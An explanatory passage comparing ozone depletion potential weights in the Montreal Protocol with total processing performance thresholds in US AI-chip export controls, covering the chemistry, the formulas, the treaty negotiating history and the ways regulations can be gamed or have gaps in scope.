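# Ozone depletion potential weighting and total processing performance thresholds for AI chips: a comparison

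## A weight for ozone chemicals and a threshold for AI chips

Ozone depletion potential (ODP) and total processing performance (TPP) are numbers that regulators use to grade products by the harm they could do. ODP comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. ODP measures how much ozone a chemical destroys compared with the same mass of a reference chemical, CFC-11. TPP comes from US export rules and measures, roughly, how much arithmetic a chip can do per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes those rules, uses TPP to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) chips need an export license for sale to China and some other countries.

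Ozone depletion potential and total processing performance both reduce something complicated to one number, and both have legal force. No published work appears to compare them directly. The treaty texts, export rules and research each cover one regime at a time, so any comparison is an inference.

### Ozone chemicals and the Montreal Protocol

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. About 90 percent of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometers above the ground. If all the ozone in the atmosphere were brought down to the surface, it would form a layer about three millimeters thick. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's UV-B radiation, ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, suppresses the immune system and damages crops. These figures and the chemistry that follows come from the Scientific Assessment Panel's *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*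 (2022), a guide by the treaty's scientific advisers.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once went into almost every refrigerator and air conditioner, and into spray cans and insulating foam. They hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them convenient to use but also lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine again (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). Because the chlorine survives each round, a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Bromine, which reaches the stratosphere partly from fire-extinguishing chemicals called halons, destroys about 60 times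 as much ozone per atom as chlorine. The loss is far worse over Antarctica, because clouds that form in the extreme winter cold convert chlorine into its reactive forms. When sunlight returns in spring, it drives the rapid ozone destruction that creates the seasonal "ozone hole."

*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, traces the treaty back to 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could significantly deplete ozone. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported the Antarctic hole, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It limits what countries produce and consume, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It does not set a general limit on emissions, which are much harder to count. The original terms were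 a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons. Later amendments turned the cuts into phaseouts and added more chemicals. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *20 Questions and Answers*, allowable production of CFCs and halons ended in January 2010, with a few very small exemptions.

The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, reported that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026. Concentrations in the atmosphere fall slowly because CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years and CFC-12 has one of about 102. ABC News reported in *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that long-term recovery is still on track.

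### AI chips and US export controls

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs improve, and most of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Running the finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic. Developers of the largest models link thousands of chips in a data center, so they need chips that can fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips, as well as calculate quickly.

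On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted exports to China and Macau of advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. A year later it rewrote the technical criteria and extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. In its analysis of the 2023 revision, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the aim as limiting China's ability to use large AI systems to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. BIS was worried about military uses such as unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic missiles, and cyberattacks. CSET considered it an open question how far the controls would slow any of this.

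The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gave a similar but longer list in November 2026. It covers more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation, all as examples of military and intelligence activities that advanced models could support. (That rule uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI," following an executive order. The change is one of wording.)

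A chip does these things only if somebody trains or runs a model on it and then puts the model to military use. The same chip could equally well recommend products to online shoppers. BIS partly allows for this by exempting the commercial recommender systems of online shops and social media companies from its new license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely. By contrast, once a molecule of CFC-11 has reached the stratosphere, its effect does not depend on who released it or why.

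### Weights, thresholds and caps

Rules about alcohol can illustrate weights, caps and thresholds. Doctors in some countries count a pint of ordinary beer as about two units and a single measure of spirits as one. The unit value is a weight, a number that converts different items into a common unit so that people can add them. Advice to drink no more than 14 units a week sets a cap, a limit on a total quantity. Suppose one of these countries also lets any shop sell drinks of up to 5 percent alcohol but requires a license to sell anything stronger. The 5 percent line is a threshold, a point on a scale at which an item's legal treatment changes.

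Under the weekly cap, a drinker may have whisky, beer or any mixture of the two, as long as the total stays within 14 units. Under the threshold, a shop without a license may not sell even one bottle of whisky but may sell any amount of 4.9 percent beer.

ODP is mainly used to weight each chemical's contribution to a capped total. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, the part of the treaty that sets out the calculation, each country multiplies its annual production of each chemical by that chemical's ODP and adds the results within each group of chemicals. It does the same for imports and exports. The treaty's term for the total is the "calculated level," and the usual unit is the ODP-tonne, a tonne of a substance multiplied by its ODP.

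The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* gives CFC-11 an ODP of 1.0 and CFC-115, in the same group, an ODP of 0.6. A country that makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-115 therefore has a calculated level of production of

1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.6 = 1,300 ODP-tonnes.

If its cap is also 1,300, it can give up 300 tonnes of CFC-11 and make 500 more tonnes of CFC-115 without changing the total. It cannot add a tonne of either chemical without cutting something else. The first cap in the *Montreal Protocol* worked this way. Each country had to keep its calculated level of consumption for the CFC group at or below its 1986 level. Halons had a separate total, so a country could not cut halons to allow more CFCs.

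TPP is mainly used as a threshold for individual chips. Under the October 2023 criteria, as CSET describes them, a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a regular license for export to China, and BIS will refuse most applications. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times that threshold. A data-center chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also need a license if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, is high enough. Below 1,600, these criteria don't require a license.

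Ten chips with a TPP of 1,500 each have a combined TPP of 15,000, close to that of one H100. If an exporter ships each chip on a separate circuit board, none crosses a threshold, however many it ships. Chips on a single board count together, so a manufacturer cannot avoid a threshold by dividing a large product into smaller chips on the same board. Ten weak chips are probably a poor substitute for one strong one, because passing data between them adds overhead. But CSET suggests that officials may have lowered the threshold in 2023 because Chinese companies could use weaker chips in larger numbers.

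BIS's basic test for whether a chip needs a license applies to the TPP of one product at a time, but BIS has also written rules that cap the combined TPP of many chips.

### Gaming, violations and gaps in scope

A regulation can fail to prevent harm for reasons unrelated to its metric, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of failure.

Gaming is a lawful change to a product or mix of products that improves the score without a matching reduction in harm. The 4.9 percent beer is a mild case. After October 2022, Nvidia designed chips for China that legally avoided the original rule's limit on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with other chips. But BIS believed such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability," and in 2023 it dropped the interconnect limit and changed the criteria.

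Many lawful responses to a metric are not gaming. When manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), they moved to chemicals with much lower ODPs and reduced the damage to ozone, which is the sort of switch a weight is supposed to encourage. According to the Scientific Assessment Panel, HCFCs are 88 to 98 percent less effective at depleting ozone than the same amount of CFC-11. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which came next, have an ODP of zero because they contain no chlorine or bromine. Switching to them was not gaming either, because it reduced the harm to ozone. But many HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so the switch created a climate problem, which ODP does not measure, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase down HFCs as well.

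Smuggling an H100 into China and making CFC-11 in secret are both outright violations. A more accurate ODP or a better formula for TPP would not expose secret production or stop smuggling. The Panel counts unreported emissions of CFC-11 among the smaller reasons why ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine are declining more slowly than scientists projected in 2007. Illegal trade was still on the agenda when the treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026, but they failed to agree on new measures to strengthen licensing and reporting. In the same month, BIS began to require licenses for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk that buyers there would divert the chips elsewhere. US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

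A rule has a gap in scope when something it never covered causes harm. The Montreal Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exclusion to an assumption that only 0.5 percent of production would escape. The Panel had already named feedstock emissions as one of the main reasons for the slower decline. The treaty also leaves out very short-lived chlorine gases such as dichloromethane, which has become substantially more abundant in recent years. These gases, including those from natural sources, supplied about 4 percent of the chlorine entering the stratosphere in 2020.

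The most obvious gap in the chip rules was rental. CSET pointed out after the 2023 revision that Chinese companies could still rent time on advanced chips from cloud providers in other countries. Renting a chip doesn't change its TPP, so no change to the formula would have helped. BIS restricted this in its November 2026 rule, which requires a license for chips going to data centers abroad that will give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries remote access to a significant volume of computing power.

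### Two tests for a metric

Violations and gaps in scope aside, there are two questions about the metric itself. Can a regulated party improve its score without reducing harm, and do equal scores mean equal harm?

The harm that ODP weights measure is ozone loss. If the weights are right, emitting 100 ODP-tonnes of CFC-11 should destroy as much ozone as emitting 100 ODP-tonnes of CFC-115. The match is not perfect, because the Scientific Assessment Panel notes that some of the treaty's values differ from current scientific ones. For TPP, the harm comes from the military, weapons, cyber and intelligence uses that BIS names. Two chips with equal TPP may move data at considerably different speeds, which makes one more useful than the other for training a large model. Even identical chips can do very different amounts of harm if one goes to a weapons laboratory and the other to an online shop.

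If a lower score always meant less harm, there would be nothing to game. But an inaccurate score may still be hard to game if nobody can exploit the error. A chemical company can choose which CFC to make, but it cannot redesign CFC-11 to have a lower ODP, because the molecule would no longer be CFC-11. A chip designer has much more freedom, since TPP is partly a design choice. A threshold also gives designers a reason to adjust a chip's TPP, even where the metric is accurate. Under the 2023 criteria, a consumer graphics chip with a TPP of 4,800 is subject to the controls and one with a TPP of 4,799 is not, though their capabilities are almost identical.

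## What ozone depletion potential measures and how accurate it is

The atmospheric scientist Donald Wuebbles introduced ozone depletion potential (ODP) in 1981, six years before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Policymakers needed a simple way to compare the many chlorine and bromine compounds that industry was selling. The treaty had already made ODP a legal weight by 1989, when Cox, Wuebbles and colleagues called it "a guideline or quick reference" in *Halocarbon Ozone Depletion and Global Warming Potentials*, a chapter of that year's international ozone assessment.

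To define ODP, suppose that industry releases the same mass of a gas every year without end. The gas builds up until natural processes remove as much each year as industry adds. From then on, the amount in the air stays constant, and so does the ozone loss it causes. Scientists call this a steady state. ODP is the steady-state ozone loss from gas x divided by the loss from the same yearly mass of CFC-11:

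ODP(x) = ΔO₃(x) / ΔO₃(CFC-11)

Here ΔO₃ is the change in total ozone per unit of mass emitted per year. CFC-11 has an ODP of 1 by definition.

Scientists run this experiment in computer models because they cannot run it on the real atmosphere. The 1989 chapter compared eight models from five research groups. Each group added a gas at ground level and simulated how winds carried it upward and how sunlight and chemical reactions broke it down. The groups chose emission rates large enough to remove about 1 percent of the ozone. A much smaller loss would have been indistinguishable from numerical noise, and a much larger one might not have been proportional to emissions. The groups kept background gases such as carbon dioxide and methane at the levels of the time.

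ODP is calculated at steady state, but it also measures the lifetime damage from each tonne emitted, which is what a regulator who counts tonnes needs to know. In any steady-state year, the ozone loss is the sum of the losses still caused by every earlier year's emissions. That sum equals the total damage that a single year's emissions do over time. Cox and colleagues report a check by the chemical company DuPont, which modeled one year of emissions followed by none and added up the ozone loss over time. HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, did 0.047 times the cumulative damage of CFC-11, compared with a steady-state ODP of 0.042 in the same model.

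### The formula, term by term

A full model run for every chemical would take a lot of work. Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2022), in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, list hundreds of compounds and take their ODPs either from models or from a shortcut that they call semi-empirical, because it combines measured properties with a simple rule. For a gas x that contains chlorine, the shortcut is

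ODP(x) = (n / 3) × (f / f₁₁) × (τ / τ₁₁) × (M₁₁ / M)

The subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11.

In the formula, n is the number of chlorine atoms in the molecule, which is divided by 3 because CFC-11 has three. The fractional release factor, f, is the share of the gas's chlorine that has broken free in the part of the stratosphere under study. Chlorine still bound in the molecule does not destroy ozone. The lifetime, τ, is the time natural processes take to remove about 63 percent of the gas, and a longer lifetime lets more of it accumulate. The formula divides by the molecular mass, M, because ODP compares equal masses, and a tonne of a lighter gas contains more molecules.

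For gases with bromine, each bromine atom counts as 60 chlorine atoms. Halon-1211, which has one atom of each, therefore has an n of 61. (Iodine gets a factor of about 250, though iodine gases rarely last long enough to reach the stratosphere.)

The worked example below uses lifetimes from NOAA's *What emissions from human activities lead to ozone depletion?*, part of a 2018 guide hosted by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant in cars and home refrigerators, has two chlorine atoms, a lifetime of 102 years against 52 for CFC-11, and a molecular mass of 120.9 against 137.4. Leaving out the release term for the moment gives

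(2 / 3) × (102 / 52) × (137.4 / 120.9) ≈ 1.49

A tonne of CFC-12 eventually delivers about one and a half times as much chlorine to the stratosphere as a tonne of CFC-11, but its ODP in the same guide is only 0.73. If the formula is right, the release ratio f / f₁₁ must be about 0.49, so CFC-12 has released only about half as large a share of its chlorine as CFC-11 where the ozone loss takes place. CFC-12 releases chlorine more slowly because of the same stability that lets it last twice as long.

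The same arithmetic works for other gases. The release ratios in the last column below are inferred by working backwards from the published ODPs.

| Gas | Halogen term (n / 3) | Lifetime term | Mass term | Product of the three | Published ODP | Implied release ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.59 | 0.12 | 0.034 | 0.28 |
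| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.33 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Halon-1211 | 20.3 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 1.33 |
| Halon-1301 | 20.0 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 23.1 | 15.2 | 0.66 |

HCFC-22 scores low mainly because its molecule contains a hydrogen atom. In the lower atmosphere, a reactive fragment called the hydroxyl radical (OH) pulls hydrogen atoms off molecules, which starts to break them up. CFCs have no hydrogen, so hydroxyl barely reacts with them. Halon-1301 scores high because it contains bromine. If a bromine atom destroyed no more ozone than a chlorine atom, halon-1301's ODP would be about 0.25.

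Weighting by ODP can change the apparent size of a trend as well as the ranking of gases. Daniel, Reimann and colleagues (2022), in *Scenarios and Information for Policymakers*, found that the mass of ozone-depleting substances used as factory feedstocks grew by 75 percent between 2009 and 2019. Measured in ODP-tonnes, feedstock use grew by only 41 percent, because use of HCFC-22, which has a low ODP, grew fastest.

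### Why one number is enough for long-lived gases

CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, and winds spread it around the world in a year or two. A tonne that leaks from refrigerators in Norway therefore does the same damage as a tonne from a foam factory in Brazil.

The damage is also roughly additive, which is why it makes sense to sum ODP-tonnes. As long as each contribution is small, two tonnes of a gas destroy about twice as much ozone as one, and a tonne of CFC-11 does about the same harm whether or not someone also releases a tonne of CFC-113.

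A molecule's ODP depends on the composition of the atmosphere, which changes over time. In one set of model runs that Cox and colleagues describe, modelers raised carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and bromine to levels that seemed possible within a century. The ODP of CFC-12 rose only from 0.92 to 0.96, but that of HCFC-22 rose by about a third, from 0.046 to 0.062. Methane uses up hydroxyl that would otherwise break down HCFC-22, so more of the gas reaches the stratosphere.

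Bromine is a harder case because much of the ozone that halons destroy is lost in reactions involving both bromine and chlorine, so a halon does more damage when the stratosphere already holds a lot of chlorine. In 1989, three models gave halon-1301 ODPs of 7.8, 13.2 and 16.0. Cox and colleagues thought it made more sense to compare bromine gases with one another, using halon-1301 as the reference, and gave figures relative to CFC-11 only "for historical purposes." The treaty, however, kept CFC-11 as the reference for all substances.

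A global average can also hide large regional differences. None of the 1989 models included the cloud chemistry behind the Antarctic ozone hole. As an upper limit for polar regions, the 1989 chapter used the total chlorine that each gas carries into the stratosphere, whether or not it is later released. CFC-115 scored 2.0 on that measure, compared with an ODP of 0.3 to 0.5 in the models. The true polar figure probably lies between the two. It was unclear at the time how much the polar effect should raise the global figure, because polar air mixes with the rest of the stratosphere when the hole breaks up each spring.

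### Treaty values and scientific values

Scientists working for the treaty publish a new assessment about every four years. The latest complete one dates from 2022. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the executive summary of the next one is available and the full report will follow at the end of 2026. Burkholder and colleagues warn that their ODPs may differ from the treaty's because theirs take account of newer laboratory data and methods.

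The table compares the weights in the Ozone Secretariat's text of Annex A with the 1989 model results and with NOAA's 2018 list.

| Gas | Treaty ODP | Range of 1989 models | 2018 scientific ODP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.73 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.81 |
| Halon-1211 | 3.0 | 2.2–3.5 | 6.9 |
| Halon-1301 | 10.0 | 7.8–16.0 | 15.2 |

The treaty's numbers were reasonable when negotiators chose them, since all of them fall within the range of the 1989 models' estimates. The value for CFC-113 is still almost exactly right. The treaty now overstates the harm from CFC-12 by about 37 percent, and it wrongly ranks CFC-12 above CFC-113. It understates the harm from halons. A tonne of halon-1301 does about 1.5 times as much damage as its legal weight implies, and a tonne of halon-1211 does about 2.3 times as much.

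The rise for halon-1211 probably comes from a better understanding of how bromine destroys ozone. A better estimate of its lifetime can't explain the rise, because the 2018 figure of 16 years falls within the 12 to 18 years given by the 1989 models. The 1989 chapter had warned that its halon values might be too low, because the models produced too little reactive chlorine in the lower stratosphere near the poles in early spring.

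A note to Annex A calls the values estimates and adds that they "will be reviewed and revised periodically." Article 2 allows the member countries to adjust the ODPs after a scientific assessment, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Yet the treaty still lists halon-1211 at 3.0 and halon-1301 at 10.0.

The likely reasons are practical, though this is an inference from how the caps work. Each country's early limits were percentages of its own past total, and a new weight would change both the past total and the current one. Suppose a country made 1,000 tonnes each of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the base year, and then had to halve its total. Under the treaty's weights, it could comply by giving up CFC-12 altogether, leaving exactly 1,000 ODP-tonnes. If the weight of CFC-12 then fell to 0.73, the base-year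 total would shrink to 1,730 and the cap to 865. The country would be in breach without having increased production. Countries with a different mix would gain from the same revision, so every proposed update would help some countries and hurt others.

The question also lost most of its importance for CFCs and halons once their caps reached zero, because zero tonnes count as zero at any weight. Scientists use current values to project the recovery of the ozone layer, so the old legal values don't distort their forecasts.

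### When the damage happens

A steady-state ODP counts all the damage a gas will ever do, regardless of when. Gases with short lifetimes do their damage early. Cox and colleagues illustrated this with two gases that start to enter the air at a constant rate, one with a lifetime of 5 years and the other 100. The first reaches its full concentration within a few decades, but the ratio between the two takes about 400 years to settle. Until then, the short-lived gas does more harm, relative to the other, than its ODP indicates.

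Susan Solomon and Daniel Albritton proposed time-dependent ODPs in 1992 to deal with this. A time-dependent ODP counts only the damage done within a chosen period, such as 20 or 100 years, and divides it by the damage that CFC-11 does in the same period. *Dataset with updated ozone depletion characterization factors for life cycle impact assessment* converts steady-state values with a short formula. Apart from a three-year adjustment, it assumes that a gas with lifetime τ has done a fraction

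F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

of its total damage after t years. To get the time-dependent ODP, multiply the steady-state ODP by F(t) for the gas and divide by F(t) for CFC-11.

After 20 years, CFC-11 has done about 32 percent of its eventual damage, while methyl chloroform, a cleaning solvent with a lifetime of five years, has done about 98 percent. Methyl chloroform's ODP over 20 years is therefore about three times its steady-state value. The following estimates apply the simplified formula to the 2018 lifetimes and ODPs.

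| Gas | Lifetime (years) | ODP over 20 years | ODP over 100 years | Steady-state ODP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl chloroform | 5 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| HCFC-22 | 12 | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Halon-1301 | 65 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| CFC-12 | 102 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

CFC-12 is about five times as harmful as methyl chloroform in the steady state, but about equally harmful over 20 years. Both comparisons are valid, and a regulator can't choose between them on chemistry alone. Someone who wants to limit skin cancer in the next generation has reason to prefer the 20-year figures. Under the treaty's single weight, ozone lost in 2300 in effect counts no less than ozone lost next year.

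CFC-115, with a lifetime of 540 years, is the most extreme case among the original CFCs. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* estimates leaks of this and other CFCs from factories that make HFCs, and notes that most of the ozone damage from CFC-115 will come after the stratosphere's chlorine and bromine have returned to their 1980 levels. By the simplified formula, CFC-115 does about 17 percent of its damage in the first century, so its 100-year ODP is about a fifth of its steady-state ODP.

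### Gases that never mix

A single ozone depletion potential for a gas assumes that the gas mixes through the atmosphere wherever it is released. This assumption fails for very short-lived substances, which break down within weeks or months. Dichloromethane, a solvent used in paint strippers, is one example. Most of it breaks down in the lower atmosphere, and rain washes out the products. The damage to ozone depends on how much reaches the stratosphere before this happens, so a tonne released near the tropics, where storms quickly lift air to great heights, is likely to do more harm than a tonne released in a northern winter.

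For gases with lifetimes under about half a year, Burkholder and colleagues call their figures representative values that are "most likely not valid" for every time and place of emission. A regulator could still assign such a gas an average weight, but emissions with the same score would no longer do the same harm. A more accurate rule would need a separate weight for each region and season, and companies might then move production to wherever the weight was lowest. That would count as gaming only if the regional weights were wrong, since the weights should encourage moves that reduce the damage.

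Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. One hundred units correspond to a layer one millimeter thick at ground level, and the whole ozone layer comes to about 300. Daniel and colleagues project that if dichloromethane emissions stay at their present level, they will lower the global average by 0.8 to 1.7 units between 2020 and 2070, compared with no further emissions. Ending all future emissions of the substances controlled by the treaty, which do not include dichloromethane, would raise the average by about 2 units over the same period. The wide range for dichloromethane shows how hard its effect is to estimate. Cutting emissions would work quickly, because the gas and its products leave the stratosphere within a few years.

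### Nitrous oxide and very large emissions

More than half of the world's nitrous oxide emissions come from natural sources, mainly soils and oceans. Fertilized soils are the main human source. The gas contains neither chlorine nor bromine, but part of it turns into nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, which also destroy ozone. The semi-empirical formula gives nitrous oxide a score of zero because the gas has no halogen atoms to count. The original definition does cover it, because it is based only on how much ozone is lost per tonne emitted, whatever the chemistry.

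A. R. Ravishankara, John Daniel and Robert Portmann made that calculation in 2009 and found that nitrous oxide has an ODP of 0.017, about half that of HCFC-22. The low figure is misleading on its own because people emit so much of the gas. Multiplying it by the mass emitted showed that nitrous oxide was the most important ozone-depleting emission from human activity at the time. The treaty doesn't control nitrous oxide, which is a gap in its scope. The metric works rather well here, since multiplying ODP by tonnage is enough to reveal the problem.

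Methyl chloride, which comes mostly from natural sources, is another example. NOAA gives it an ODP of only 0.015 but estimates its 2016 emissions at roughly 4.5 to 6.9 million tonnes, or 68,000 to 103,000 ODP-tonnes. That is about as much as that year's CFC-11 emissions of 61,000 to 84,000 tonnes.

Nitrous oxide fits poorly with the assumption that contributions simply add. Nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, but they also bind reactive chlorine into less harmful compounds, so the net effect of a tonne depends on how much chlorine is present. As the chlorine from CFCs declines, this protective effect shrinks and each tonne of nitrous oxide should do more net damage. An ODP calculated for the atmosphere of 2000 may therefore be somewhat low for 2060. Nitrous oxide's effect on ozone is still large enough to matter for policy. Daniel and colleagues compared a middle path for nitrous oxide emissions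 with the strongest reductions in their set of scenarios, and found that the reductions would add an average of 0.5 Dobson units of ozone between 2020 and 2070. That is about a quarter of the gain from ending all emissions of controlled substances.

### Integrated ozone depletion

ODP compares one gas with another; it doesn't measure how much ozone a particular leak or illegal factory will destroy. To assess a particular emission, scientists have usually estimated how long it would delay the return of ozone, or of the chlorine and bromine that destroy it, to 1980 levels. Daniel and colleagues calculate, for example, that the unexpected CFC-11 emissions of 2012 to 2019, between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes, will delay the return of chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes to 1980 levels by about a year.

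Pyle, Keeble and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated ozone depletion as a metric for ozone recovery*, argue that the delay in recovery can be an ambiguous or even useless measure. For example, a burst of dichloromethane in 2027 would destroy ozone for a few years and then disappear, without affecting a recovery date decades later. The measure would also miss most of the damage from CFC-115, which would occur after that date. By the middle of the century, chlorine and bromine will be falling so slowly that a slight change in their level can move the recovery date by years. In the 2022 assessment, the projected date moved back by four years at middle latitudes and seven at the poles, mainly because of a larger estimate of the CFCs still held in old foam and equipment.

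Pyle and colleagues propose integrated ozone depletion (IOD) instead, which adds up the ozone lost for as long as an emission's effect lasts. An emission that thins the ozone layer by one Dobson unit for five years has an IOD of five Dobson-unit-years, as does one that thins it by a tenth of a unit for 50 years. To calculate IOD, they need only the size of the emission and the gas's lifetimes in the atmosphere as a whole and in the stratosphere. The team's university, Cambridge, presents IOD as a way to judge new emissions of illegal or unregulated substances.

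IOD is closely related to ODP, because a steady-state ODP already compares the cumulative damage from equal masses of two gases. For long-lived gases, multiplying an emission's ODP-tonnes by the IOD of one tonne of CFC-11 should give a good estimate of its IOD. Unlike ODP, IOD is an absolute quantity, so a government can estimate how much ozone a batch of smuggled refrigerant will destroy and compare that with the benefit of, say, destroying old refrigerators. Like ODP, it doesn't account for timing, since a Dobson-unit-year counts the same in any century. IOD was proposed as a complement to ODP, which remains simpler for weighting one chemical against another.

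## How the Montreal Protocol groups chemicals and limits their weighted total

The Montreal Protocol limits weighted totals and lets each country choose its own mix of chemicals. If the treaty's ODPs contain errors, a country can therefore meet its limit and still do more damage than the limit implies. Such errors would do little harm if every country had to cut every chemical by the same percentage, because halving each chemical halves the damage whatever the weights are.

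### From tonnes to a calculated level

Each country reports its production, imports and exports to the Ozone Secretariat every year. According to OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016), a fact sheet on which ODP values apply, these reports are the basis of every country's official totals. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113. Under the treaty's ODPs of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, its calculated level of production is

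1,000 × 1.0 + 1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 2,400 ODP-tonnes.

If the country also imports 200 tonnes of CFC-113 (160 ODP-tonnes) and exports 300 tonnes of CFC-12 (300 ODP-tonnes), its calculated level of consumption is

2,400 + 160 − 300 = 2,260 ODP-tonnes.

Under the Ozone Secretariat's text of Article 3, since 1993 countries have not been allowed to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty when calculating their consumption. Without this rule, a country could lower its consumption figure by selling to buyers who had no limit of their own. If 100 of the 300 exported tonnes went to a country outside the treaty, consumption would come to 2,360.

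The treaty caps both production and consumption because the United States and the European Community could not agree on which one to cap. Counting emissions directly was impractical. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, states that less than 2 percent of CFCs and halons escape during production and that most of the rest escapes from widely scattered users. The Community wanted to limit production only. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated this article for the United States, told ADST, an archive of American diplomats' oral histories, that Europe exported about 40 percent of what it made. Under a production cap alone, European companies could have kept their home market fully supplied by cutting exports, and foreign customers would have borne the shortage. Reinstein and a counterpart from the European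 Commission agreed over dinner to cap both. Neither had authority to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

Countries can also transfer production rights to one another, which lets a company close an underused plant in one country and run a plant in another at full capacity. These transfers are measured in ODP-tonnes too, so they rely on the same weights.

Governments added HFCs to the treaty in 2016. Under Article 3, countries calculate their HFC totals in the same way, but they multiply the amount of each HFC by its global warming potential, which compares its effect on the climate with that of carbon dioxide.

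### Why negotiators chose a basket

The US proposal included a weighted sum from early on. The *Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons*, a US text that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) circulated in November 1986, would have required each country to multiply the amount of each chemical by its "ozone depletion weight" and add the results. The total would then fall by 20, 50 and finally 95 percent.

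Other governments were not ready to regulate so many chemicals. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled in a US Senate statement that a treaty had seemed unlikely when the talks began. At the February 1987 session in Vienna, all the experts agreed on limiting CFC-11 and CFC-12 but disagreed about almost everything else. Japan's representative favored regulating those two immediately and deciding on others after a scientific review, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). Japan's large electronics industry used CFC-113 as a cleaning solvent. Reinstein said CFC solvents were attractive because water left traces on semiconductor chips that stopped them from working properly.

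At the next session, in Geneva in April, scientists recommended regulating all the long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals (those with no hydrogen in the molecule) as a group, rather than only two chemicals. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) includes their estimate that CFC-11 and CFC-12 accounted for 70 percent of predicted ozone depletion and CFC-113 for about 12 percent. Companies made little CFC-114 or CFC-115 at the time, but both are long-lived and have high ODPs. If the treaty left them out, companies could switch to them and the ozone layer would gain little. Delegates agreed to consider substances "in combination," which UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, called a major advance.

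A separate limit on each of the five CFCs would also have blocked that switch, without any need for weights. But a basket, as negotiators called a group with a shared limit, was more flexible. A country that depended on CFC-113 could keep using it and make deeper cuts elsewhere, such as in aerosol sprays. McDonald points out that many countries could meet the early cuts just by restricting aerosols. The United States no longer had that option because it had banned most aerosols in 1978.

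The basket probably made limits on CFC-113 easier for Japan to accept. In 1988 a British member of Parliament asked whether Britain had pressed Japan to accept them. The minister replied that it had not, and that Japan had already ratified the treaty, which covered CFC-113 (Hansard, *greenhouse effect*).

### Several ways to cut a total in half

The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their CFC totals by mid-1998. The country with 2,400 ODP-tonnes of production would have to cut to 1,200, which it could do in many ways. The table lists some of them and the resulting ozone damage, calculated with the 2018 scientific ODPs of 1 for CFC-11, 0.73 for CFC-12 and 0.81 for CFC-113.

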